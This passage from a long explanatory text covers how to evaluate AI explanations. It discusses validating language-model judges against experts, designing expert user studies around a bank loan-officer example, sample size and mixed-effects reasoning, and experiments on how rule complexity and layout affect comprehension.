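7. Adjust the prompt on one set of explanations and report the results on another.

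Adjusting the judges can help a great deal. Haldar and colleagues trained simple statistical models on the two judges' internal activity and the experts' ratings of 1,280 summaries. On 320 other summaries, agreement with the experts on fluency rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen. The judges' internal activity therefore contained information about quality that was missing from their scores. This technique requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't offer for most of the strongest models, but anyone can correct a rubric after seeing where the experts disagree with it.

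Testing the judge on more explanations gives a more precise estimate of its agreement with the experts. If their correlation is 0.60 on 100 explanations, the true value could be from about 0.46 to 0.71. With 300 explanations, the range narrows to about 0.52 to 0.67. Three loan officers who each need two minutes per letter could rate 300 letters in a total of 30 hours, a modest amount of time for a bank that will send thousands. For legal explanations that take an hour each to assess, the same test would take 900 hours.

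A language model that passes validation can replace one expert, but not necessarily a panel. If a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.57, as in the study of research ideas, the average of three experts has a reliability of 0.80. The validation also covers only one model with one prompt. Liu and colleagues' five judges scored from 0.43 to 0.59 on the same ideas. A bank that changes to another model or version should therefore repeat the test on a sample of letters.

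## Designing a study with domain experts

Researchers can test a metric or a language-model judge only against expert ratings, so those ratings have to be good, but often they aren't. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) found that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebic explanations. Most also do little to reflect real users and conditions.

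Suppose the bank's loan officers review the AI system's refusals before the letters go out. They now see a feature list (income 0.6, debt 0.4). An engineer has written a replacement: "The system refused because income is below 30,000 and debt is above 10,000. With a debt of 10,000 or less, it would have approved the loan." The bank wants to know whether the officers find the replacement clearer than the list.

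### The claim under test

The claim "The new explanations are clear" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the readers, the purpose or the comparison. A better version is "Loan officers who review refusals find the new explanations easier to understand than the feature list, and can say more accurately what would have reversed a refusal." The first half is about perceived clarity and the second is about actual understanding, so the study needs a measure for each.

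The same officer may need different things from an explanation depending on its purpose. She needs the thresholds if she is checking refusals for mistakes, but if she is phoning applicants, she needs one reason she can repeat to them. Hullman and her co-authors similarly ask anyone who proposes a new explanation method to name the task it should improve and say how they expect people to use it.

The bank should also decide in advance which measure counts most and how big a difference would matter, such as half a point on a five-point scale. Otherwise it could measure clarity, satisfaction, trust, speed and accuracy, and then report whichever came out best.

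### Experts and cases

The participants should be people who do the job. To let readers judge this, the study report should give their role, years of practice, how often they handle this kind of case and how the researchers found them. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* recruited only ten clinicians but chose them by specialty and by whether they had at least ten years' experience, so readers can see which groups the ratings represent.

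Participants should also have no stake in the result. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), six ophthalmologists looked for signs of diabetic eye disease with and without explanations, and three of them were co-authors. These three may well have been impartial, but they presumably knew which condition the team hoped would do better. The bank should leave out any officer who helped write the new explanations.

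The cases should come from the officers' real workload, preferably by random draw, and include some that the system got wrong. In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (Haghbin, Rashidi et al., 2026), two physicians reviewed explanations of a model that detects signs of dementia in speech. The physicians agreed with each other on 98% of 70 cases (kappa = 0.85), but the researchers had drawn all 70 from cases that the model classified correctly. The result therefore doesn't show how the explanations look when the model is wrong, which is when a physician most needs to notice something odd.

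### What to compare the explanation with

If the officers rate only the new explanation and give it 4.2 out of 5, the bank learns little, because they might have given the feature list 4.3. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* has this problem. Ten of 12 cardiologists agreed that an explanation of an abnormal heartbeat was clear, but they saw no other explanation to compare it with.

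Three comparisons are useful, and each rules out a different reading of the result.

| The officer sees | Example | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| The decision alone | "Refused" | Whether the new explanation adds anything to the decision |
| A placebic explanation | "The system checked this application against the bank's lending conditions and refused it" | Whether the content matters, or just having some text |
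| The existing practice | The feature list | Whether the bank should switch |

Researchers often don't test whether experts do better with a prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment by Scott Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with an AI system that gave both a prediction and an explanation than with their own knowledge alone. No group saw only the prediction, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the explanation.

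Officers who see only the decision can't rate the clarity of an explanation. To compare all the groups, the bank needs a question that every officer can answer, such as "I understand why the system refused this application". It can then ask the groups that saw an explanation whether it was easy to understand.

### When the same people rate the same thing twice

A less demanding design is to ask people for ratings before and after they see an explanation. Nair and Anish (2026), in *From Regulation to Requirements*, did this for a system that reads European laws, derives software requirements from them, and explains each requirement in plain language. One such requirement is to delete someone's personal data after an approved request. Of the 25 practitioners who took part, 15 were mostly software developers and eight were requirements engineers or analysts, whose job is to work out what software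 has to do.

Participants read five requirements without explanations and rated how well they understood each one and how confident they would be in acting on it. Then they saw the same requirements with explanations and answered the same questions. Average comprehension rose from 3.29 to 4.17 out of 5, and confidence rose from 2.44 to 3.42. The share of cases in which participants could identify a concern or ambiguity rose from 40% to 59%. Nair and Anish conclude that the explanations significantly improved comprehension.

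The explanations may have caused the improvement, since explaining a legal phrase like "undue delay" should help a developer. But all participants were also reading the requirements for the second time, and a text usually seems easier on a second reading. They could probably also guess that the researchers hoped for higher ratings in the second round. The design can't separate these effects from the effect of the explanations, and a small p-value shows only that the ratings rose.

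A control group would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of rereading. Half of the participants could have read the requirements twice, either without explanations or with placebic ones the second time. If their ratings had risen from 3.3 to 3.9, the explanations would account for about 0.3 of the 0.9-point gain. If their ratings had stayed at 3.3, the explanations would account for all of it. Participants only rated their own comprehension, so a few questions about what each requirement meant would have shown whether they understood more or just felt that they did.

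### Blinding and order

Officers should not know which explanation is the new one, who or what wrote it, or how it scored on any metric. An officer who sees "faithfulness: 0.94" next to an explanation may rate it higher because of the score, and the bank would then find a correlation between the metric and the ratings that its own study had created. Haghbin and colleagues set a good example by having their two physicians work without seeing the model's classification, the true diagnosis or each other's ratings.

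Perfect blinding is impossible when the explanations look different, as a feature list and a sentence do. The bank can still give them neutral names, use the same layout, and avoid telling participants that one comes from an improved system.

The order of the explanations can matter a great deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who began with explanations written by a language model got 43.1% of the early answers right, compared with 20.0% for people who began with the other type. This result was exploratory, but a difference that large could easily hide the effect being studied. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which different participants see the conditions in different orders. At the bank, each officer could rate both explanations of every case in two sittings some weeks apart, with half the officers starting with the new explanation.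 Repetition would still affect the ratings, but about equally for both explanations.

In each session, the officers should rate clarity before taking any test of understanding. People change their minds about how well they understand something after seeing their test results, as the lenders in Chromik and colleagues' experiment did. The bank should therefore withhold the results until the officers have finished.

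If the bank also wants to measure the officers' decisions, it has to choose when they see the AI's output. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and lay people looked at images of skin. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, participants relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Having officers record their own opinion first reduces this effect and shows what the explanation changed. But if officers see everything at once in their daily work, the bank's study should include that version too.

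### What each task can show

The table shows five tasks the bank could set, starting with the quickest.

| Task | What the loan officer does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Says how far she agrees that the explanation is easy to understand | Perceived clarity |
| Ranking | Picks the clearer of two explanations of one refusal | Relative clarity |
| Question answering | Says which debt would have reversed the refusal | Whether she read the explanation correctly |
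| Forward simulation | Predicts the decision for an applicant with an income of 28,000 and a debt of 9,000 | Whether she can apply the explanation to new cases |
| Real decision | Upholds or overturns the refusal | Whether the explanation helps her do her job |

Ratings can show large differences quickly. In *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 28 psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated seven ways of explaining a model that predicts the risk of psychosis from interviews. Charts of influential words averaged 2.18 out of 5 for interpretability, while a chart of symptoms with a short written summary averaged 4.32. The questionnaire took ten minutes, so the study used less than five hours of experts' time. The ratings are good evidence of which format these experts preferred to read, but they don't show whether the experts read the summaries correctly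 or whether the summaries would change anyone's diagnosis.

Some questions seem to measure experts' performance but only record their opinion of it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists examples such as "Did the tool improve your accuracy in grading splenic injuries?" A surgeon's answer shows whether she believes her accuracy improved. To find out whether it did, researchers have to check her gradings.

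Question answering is easy to mark, but an officer may answer correctly by finding the right number in the text. Forward simulation requires more understanding, but it works less well with experts because an experienced loan officer can often predict a refusal without any explanation. The most informative cases are therefore those in which the system and a sensible officer would disagree. The group that sees only decisions provides the baseline. If it predicts 80% of the outcomes correctly and the group with explanations predicts 82%, the officers have learned almost nothing from the explanations.

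An officer's real decision is the best measure of whether an explanation is useful, but a poor measure of whether it is clear. She may understand the explanation and make the same decision as before because she had already spotted the problem. She may also find it clear and make a worse decision because of it. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes such a case. Participants matched scientific papers with suitable reviewers, and some saw highlights on passages picked out by established explanation methods. Most participants who saw the highlights believed they were helpful, yet they made significantly worse choices. These participants were stand-ins for the scientists who normally do the matching, so the result may not hold for those scientists.

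### Three fraud analysts and 3,500 purchases

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts on their real task, reviewing purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer uses a model that gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the rest.

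The researchers randomly assigned real past purchases to seven groups of 500. In one group, the analysts saw only the data about the purchase, and in another they also saw the model's score. In three more groups, they also saw a feature list from one of three established methods, with six facts colored green if they pointed away from fraud and red if they pointed towards it. The last two groups were placebos, with six random facts in one and six irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the purchase's time stamp, in the other.

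The researchers' main measure was percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost to the analysts' mistakes. With the settings they chose, a legitimate purchase of $100 is worth $400, because the customer will probably come back. Blocking it costs $80 on average, since some customers pay another way and most return. Approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 costs $300.

Suppose two analysts each review 100 purchases of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 85 × $400 = $34,000. Each blocked legitimate purchase loses $80 of that and each approved fraud loses $300, and an analyst's regret is the share of the $34,000 lost. One analyst blocks ten legitimate purchases and approves seven frauds, so her regret is (10 × 80 + 7 × 300) / 34,000, or 8.5%. The other blocks 14 legitimate purchases and approves three frauds, so his regret is 5.9%. Both made 17 mistakes,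 so both are 83% accurate.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP explanations | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter explanations | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| With LIME explanations | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| With random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
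| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

The score saved the analysts an average of 28 seconds per purchase. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in the share of purchases they passed to a senior colleague, from 5.9% to 2.2%, because the researchers counted each referral as ten extra minutes. Explanations didn't significantly improve regret or accuracy, and two of the three explanation methods made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos led to much the same decisions as the real explanations.

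The analysts were sure of their decisions more often with real explanations than with the score alone, by more than ten percentage points. They rated the information lower when given random or irrelevant facts than when given no explanation. So they could tell real explanations from fake ones and preferred the real ones, although neither kind helped them catch fraud. The researchers did not ask whether the explanations were clear.

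An earlier study by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues (2021) had found that explanations significantly increased accuracy. It used the same three analysts, the same retailer and the same three explanation methods, but Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the design in several ways:

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent purchases | 50% (resampled) | 15% (the real rate) |
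| Main measure | Accuracy and related scores | Percent dollar regret |
| Options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass on |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random and irrelevant facts |
| Purchases per group | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | The same in every group |

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the opposite conclusions to these changes. That is plausible, but they made all the changes at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. Chance may also have affected the results of either study.

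The later study has weaknesses too. The analysts worked through the explanation groups in sequence, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, and the researchers acknowledge that by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore the extra facts. The small number of fraudulent purchases also limited what the study could detect. Each group contained about 75, and the analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone but only 38% to 41% with real explanations. The margin of error for this difference is about 16 percentage points, so the explanations could have done substantial harm without a statistically significant result. It is therefore fair to conclude that the study found no evidence of a benefit, but not that the explanations had no effect.

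### Recent trials with clinicians

Most published studies in medicine are more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured the effect on clinicians' decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four reported no significant change. But most of the 34 compared performance before and after, or used other measures such as agreement between clinicians and the AI. In one study, performance in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included explanations, so the gain may have come from the system's predictions rather than the explanations.

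In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas with the AI's predictions alone. They then diagnosed the same images with explanations that described the suspicious features and marked where they were. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which was statistically significant but amounts to about half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

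The order of the conditions is a problem here, as it was for the software requirements. A dermatologist who sees an image again may notice something new even without an explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same group in which 116 clinicians diagnosed the same lesions three times, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis and finally with explanations. A control group that saw the images again with only the AI's diagnosis would show how much of the gain comes from seeing them again.

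Other recent trials counterbalanced the order. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted the AI's advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with a feature list. This is useful to a developer who wants clinicians to use a system, but accepting advice is good only when the advice is right.

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners 40 cases of lung disease each, with the AI's reasons shown as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The AI made more mistakes in some blocks of cases than in others. The doctors found decision trees the least tiring and trusted highlighted text most, while flowcharts took them longest. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, but the doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the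 more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. On average, each doctor made between one and two mistakes in 40 cases, which left almost no room for one format to beat another. A pilot study with a few doctors would have shown that the cases were too easy. The trial also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the formats helped.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals did their normal work of finding brief disruptions in recordings of patients' sleep. When they used an AI to check their work afterwards, the explained version improved their performance by about 30% more than the unexplained one. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. However, each version was used on a different patient's recording, and the explained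 version followed the unexplained one both times. Kraft and colleagues chose recordings on which the AI performed similarly, which helps, but practice and differences between the patients could still account for some of the gap. The explained version also showed the AI's confidence over time along with the feature lists, and either could have been responsible.

The *Nature Medicine* study had the least favorable result for explanations. HospiMedica reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, and that participants often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. If that holds elsewhere, a study that asks experts only how convincing an explanation is may favor the vaguest one.

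### How many experts

Many of these panels are small because experts are scarce. How much a small panel can establish depends on how far its members agree. The Spearman-Brown formula, which gave the reliability of averaged ratings earlier, shows the effect of adding experts. If one officer's clarity ratings have a reliability of 0.2, the average of twelve officers' ratings has a reliability of:

12 × 0.2 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75

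A reliability of 0.2 is low but realistic, since the engineers and psychologists who rated the clarity of explanations of automatic controllers showed only slightly more agreement. The table shows the results for smaller panels, along with two other calculations that treat the experts as a random sample of their profession.

| Experts | Reliability of their average rating | Chance that they all prefer the same explanation by luck | If none finds an explanation unclear, the share of the profession that still might |
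|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 25% | up to 63% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 6% | up to 45% |
| 7 | 0.64 | 2% | up to 35% |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.05% | up to 22% |

The third column assumes that each expert's overall preference is a coin toss. With three experts, even a unanimous preference is weak evidence. With five, it just misses the usual 5% threshold. With seven, it passes, but if one of the seven disagreed, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about 12%. The last column gives the upper end of the plausible range (with 95% confidence) for the share of experts who would disagree. If five officers all say an explanation is clear, as many as 45% of loan officers might disagree.

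Small panels are much better at finding faults. If 40% of officers would stumble over the phrase "revolving utilisation", a panel of five has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If one officer misreads a sentence and can say why, that is enough reason to rewrite it. Panels of three to seven are therefore useful for improving explanations, finding any that are badly unclear and planning a larger study. They can also detect large differences on which nearly everyone agrees.

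Small panels of experts can't measure moderate differences. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), eight kidney specialists were 10% more accurate with AI assistance than without it, but the p-value was 0.619. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 62% of the time. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, in which five clinicians rated explanations, sensibly describes its results as hypothesis-generating.

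### Treating experts and cases as samples

It is tempting to make up for a small panel by having each expert rate more cases. Suppose six officers rate both explanations of 40 refusals, and the new explanation scores half a point higher on average. That gives 240 pairs of ratings, which looks like a lot of data. But the bank wants to know about other officers and other refusals, so both are samples. The uncertainty in the average difference has three parts:

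variance = V(officers) / number of officers + V(cases) / number of cases + V(rest) / (officers × cases)

V(officers) measures how much the advantage of the new explanation varies from one officer to another, V(cases) measures how much it varies between refusals, and V(rest) captures variation from everything else, such as tiredness. The table shows the margins of error, assuming standard deviations of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 points (variances of 0.25, 0.64 and 1) and two minutes per rating.

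| Officers | Cases | Total time | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 16 hours | ±0.56 |
| 6 | 400 | 160 hours | ±0.53 |
| 12 | 40 | 32 hours | ±0.40 |

Using ten times as many cases barely improves the estimate, because the number of officers stays the same. Doubling the number of officers takes a fifth as much time and is enough to show that the half-point advantage is probably real. If the bank treated the 240 pairs as independent observations, it would calculate a margin of ±0.17 and claim a clear success that data from six officers can't support.

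A mixed-effects model with random effects for both experts and cases accounts for variation in both. Researchers usually average each expert's scores and compare the averages, which accounts only for variation among experts. Chanda and colleagues compared averages this way for their 76 dermatologists. If all of them saw the same 16 images, the test doesn't allow for the chance that 16 other images would have given a different result.

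If the six officers are the only ones the bank has, the claim doesn't need to generalise to other experts, and the first part of the formula drops out. The margin of error with 40 cases is then ±0.29, so the same ratings are enough to support the switch. Amarasinghe and colleagues were in this position, since their three analysts were all the analysts available for that job. Their results are good evidence for that retailer and much weaker evidence about fraud analysts in general.

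### Saving experts' time

Studies with experts are slow even when they are small. Chen and Talwalkar recall that the fraud analysts had to take time from their daily work to participate, and recommend starting with quick, rough evaluations to narrow the candidates, then testing the best ones with real users.

One of their less expensive evaluations is a simulated user, a model that researchers train to make the same decision as the expert from the same information. For the fraud task, it would receive the purchase, the score and the explanation, and learn to predict whether the purchase was fraudulent. If it does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little that an analyst could use. When the researchers tried this with the fraud data, the results matched the disappointing ones from the real analysts. But a simulated user doesn't read as a person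 does, so researchers can use it to test whether an explanation contains useful information, but not whether anyone would find it clear.

The same is true of most metrics, so the bank should use them to screen for the qualities they measure. If it has ten versions of the new explanation, deletion tests and checks for invalid counterfactuals might remove six that misdescribe the system. A few officers could then read the other four aloud, say where they get stuck and help the engineer fix the wording. The best two would go into the full study with twelve officers, alongside the feature list and a placebic explanation. The bank shouldn't use readability formulas or similarity to a reference text to choose between versions, because their link with clarity is too weak. If it does, it should also send the officers one or two of the rejected versions.

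Another way to save time is to have people rate a sample and a language model rate the rest. Nair and Anish did this when they compared their full system with a simpler one whose output was too large for people to rate. They first checked the language model's scores against their engineers' ratings and found rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.85. But they checked it only on output from the full system, where the engineers had given the explanations an average of more than 4.9 out of 5 for clarity. The check therefore included hardly any unclear explanations, which the simpler system was more likely to produce. The engineers could have spent an hour or two rating a sample from the simpler system to test the model's scores there too.

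## Rule complexity and how well people use rules

Experiments have found that some kinds of complexity in a rule slow people down much more than others. The number of conditions is only one of several things to count, but many methods that learn rules from data deliberately keep it low, because a computer can count conditions instantly and a rule with two conditions should be easier to use than one with forty. This reasoning makes rules seem to be the one kind of explanation that researchers can judge without asking anybody.

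### What researchers count

In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) list several common measures of rule complexity, including the number of rules, the number of conditions in the longest rule, the number of different features (such as income and debt) and the overlap between rules, where one case satisfies more than one rule. Researchers may also count how often the same condition reappears.

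Cognitive chunks are harder to count. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and that one item can be a whole group. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are three items to someone who recognises the American agencies. In a rule, a chunk is a group of conditions that the reader has to treat as one idea. The writer can name the group and use that name from then on, or write out the conditions each time.

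### One lending policy in three versions

Suppose the bank refuses applicants with a low income and a high debt, but only if they are also new in their job or have missed a payment. Let A stand for an income below 30,000, B for a debt above 10,000, C for less than two years in the current job, and D for a missed payment in the past year. An engineer could write this policy in three ways:

- Repeated: if A and B and C, refuse; if A and B and D, refuse.
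- Named: H means A and B; if H and C, refuse; if H and D, refuse.
- Merged: if A and B and either C or D, refuse.

All three versions refuse exactly the same people.

| Measure | Repeated | Named | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in total | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Lines | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Conditions in the longest line | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Features used | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conditions that appear twice | A and B | H | None |
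| Named chunks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The repeated and named versions have the same total. The named version has the shortest lines, but it has the most lines and a new term to learn. The merged version is the shortest overall but has the longest line, which mixes "and" with "or".

Naming a chunk removes more conditions as the policy grows. If k rules share m conditions and each adds one of its own, repeating the shared conditions in every rule takes k × (m + 1) conditions. Naming them once takes m + 2k, counting each use of the name as a condition. With two shared conditions and two rules, both versions have 6 conditions. With ten rules, the repeated version has 30 and the named version has 22.

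To say which version is simplest, someone has to decide how much each kind of complexity matters. One attempt is a formula published in July 2026 by Sabbatini, in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*. For rules that people can read in any order, it is:

effort = s^a × average of (C^c × B^b)

Here s is the number of rules. C is the effort of checking a rule's conditions, counted as 2 points for a simple comparison such as "income below 30,000". B is the number of alternative ways to satisfy the rule, which is 2 for the merged version because either condition C or condition D will do. The exponents a, b and c measure how much each kind of complexity bothers the reader. A value of 1 is neutral, and a higher value means that it bothers the reader more.

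If the definition of H counts as one more rule, a neutral reader finds the three versions equally hard:

- Repeated: 2 × 6 = 12
- Named: 3 × 4 = 12
- Merged: 1 × 6 × 2 = 12

Sabbatini also defines a non-expert, who prefers simple rules even if there are many (a = 0.7, b = c = 1.3), and an expert, who prefers few rules even if each is complicated (a = 1.3, b = c = 0.7).

| Reader | Repeated | Named | Merged |
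|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 16.7 | 13.1 | 25.3 |
| Expert | 8.6 | 11.0 | 5.7 |

The order reverses completely. The formula explicitly makes complexity depend on the reader, which a plain count does not. But Sabbatini chose the exponents without testing any readers and leaves such tests to future work, so nobody knows whether real loan officers resemble the expert in the table.

### Rules about aliens

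A group at Harvard University and Google Brain made the most detailed measurements of what slows readers down, in two related sets of experiments. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 and analysed the answers of 367. Most of the excluded participants had failed the practice questions.

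Participants read rules about what an alien likes to eat in different situations, or which medicines suit its symptoms. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge, and each question was about a different alien. An on-screen list showed which foods counted as grains or spices, and the class of each drug.

In the 2018 experiments, participants only checked whether a recommendation fitted the rules. Lage and colleagues added two tasks, in which participants either chose a suitable food or drug themselves or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change how well the recommendation suited it.

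The researchers varied the number of lines (from 2 to 10), the number of chunks (from 1 to 5), whether the chunks had names, and how often conditions reappeared. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The table converts the researchers' estimates into the extra seconds each change added to a correct answer. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

| Change | 2018 experiments | 2019 experiments |
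|---|---|---|
| Eight more lines | 26 to 30 | 8 to 9 |
| Four more chunks | 18 to 34 | 24 |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | 12 to 15 | 8 to 13 |
| Three more repetitions of the conditions | 6 to 7 | 3 to 6 (not significant) |

Lage and colleagues found that new chunks added roughly 20 seconds to response times, extra length added roughly 10, and repetition added a few at most. They point out that developers of rule-learning methods have worked hard to reduce repetition, which seems to matter least. They advise paying more attention to length and to whether and how a rule introduces new concepts.

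The time added by each chunk was fairly similar in the two studies, but the time added by each line fell by about two thirds, even though the same laboratory ran both with the same kinds of aliens. The 2019 figure is an average over three tasks, and the rules differed in other details. A developer therefore can't use "one second per line" from these experiments to predict how long a loan officer will need.

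Naming the chunks made people slower in both studies, although the researchers had expected short lines with a named concept to be faster than long lines that spelled it out. One explanation is that readers had to look up each name's definition on another line and then return. Participants also needed every chunk to reach the answer, so they couldn't skip any definitions. On this evidence, the bank's repeated version would probably be faster to use than the named one, at least for someone new to H.

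Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiments. In the 2018 medicine experiments, longer rule sets lowered accuracy slightly, while extra chunks raised it slightly, perhaps because they made people concentrate. The instructions probably explain much of this, because people told to be accurate can take longer over a hard rule and still get it right. Accuracy was much lower in pilot tests with a time limit, so a loan officer with a long queue might make mistakes on rules that only slowed these participants down.

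After each question in the 2019 experiments, participants rated how hard the explanation was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The ratings mostly rose with response times. Eight more lines added about 0.4 points, and four more chunks added 0.7 to 1.0. However, participants had a reason to dislike slow questions, because finishing sooner raised their hourly pay.

### The same rules in a different layout

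The way a rule looks on the page can matter as much as its length. The bank could also present its policy as a decision table, in which each row covers one kind of applicant and a dash means that the condition makes no difference:

| Income below 30,000 | Debt above 10,000 | Under two years in job | Missed payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | – | Lend |
| Yes | No | – | – | Lend |
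| Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Lend |

This table has 14 filled condition cells and the merged rule has four conditions, so counting conditions would make the table by far the most complex version, though it may be easier to use. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared how accurately, quickly and confidently inexperienced readers used tables, decision trees and written rules for credit decisions. People did best with the tables and preferred them.

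Tables are not always the best format. Yuan and colleagues describe one experiment in which people simulated investment strategies better with trees than with tables, and another in which structured text worked better than either trees or tables when people had to find the conditions for a particular action.

Yuan and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed only the layout. Their 18 rules used eight features, with at most three conditions per rule, and predicted whether a person had a high or low risk of an invented disease. One group saw the rules as lines of text. Three other groups saw them with each feature in its own column, so that all the conditions about calcium, for example, were in the same place. The columns contained words, small graphics or both.

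When participants worked out the most common prediction for a person with certain values, the text group needed just over 40 seconds per question. The groups with columns were 18 to 19 seconds faster, and nearly everyone in all four groups answered correctly. Using words or graphics made less than a second's difference. On a second task, in which people looked for what the high-risk or low-risk rules had in common, columns saved 7 to 11 seconds.

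Every measure of complexity was identical in the four groups, so none could have predicted that the time for the first task would fall by nearly half. Columns probably helped because people spent less time searching for the relevant conditions.

### Removing and grouping details

A developer can sometimes shorten a rule when part of it doesn't affect the cases at hand. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of doing this. Removal drops a detail that is the same in every case. If all the flowers have spiky leaves, spiky leaves can't help anyone tell them apart. Clustering combines details that lead to the same conclusion. If growing in water and growing in mud both show that a flower needs water, the explanation can group them as "water or mud".

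Participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind of plant, they saw two examples with an explanation and then classified six new ones without help. One group got full explanations, another got clustered explanations, a third got explanations with the irrelevant details removed, and a fourth got clustered explanations with the irrelevant details removed.

Both groups with clustering classified significantly more plants correctly than the group with full explanations. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy. Only the group with both changes answered significantly faster than the group with full explanations. Confidence and ratings of usefulness didn't differ significantly between the groups.

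Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence for clustering is stronger but still modest, since the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). The conclusion about removal is based on a comparison with the group that got clustering alone. The study had only 99 participants in very uneven groups, and only 15 of them had removal alone.

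The clustering result fits well with the alien experiments, in which people were faster with unnamed chunks. "Water or mud" combines two details without inventing a term for them. The bank's merged version does the same with "new in the job or missed a payment", so there is some reason to prefer it to the other two.

Removing details also carries a risk that complexity scores don't measure, because a detail that is irrelevant to one set of cases may matter in others. If every applicant so far has had a job, the bank can drop "has a job" from its explanation and still describe all its past decisions correctly, but the shorter explanation would mislead an unemployed applicant.

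### Rules or weights

A developer may have to choose between a rule and a list of feature weights like the bank's (income 0.6, debt 0.4). *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision trees with lists of weights. To use the weights, a person multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above or below zero.

The 340 participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory. They also tried to change one feature so that the AI would give the opposite answer. Some participants got a simpler explanation (a tree with two levels or a list with three weights), and others got a more complex one (a tree with three levels or a list with six weights).

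Complexity had no significant effect, and the researchers left it out of the rest of their analysis. Other differences mattered a great deal:

| Task | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predicting wines from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Changing the AI's answer about wines | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules worked better for mushrooms, where the relationships between features and outcomes were less linear and the tree was slightly smaller. Accuracy with rules fell by 11 to 15 percentage points when people could no longer see the tree, while accuracy with weights didn't change significantly.

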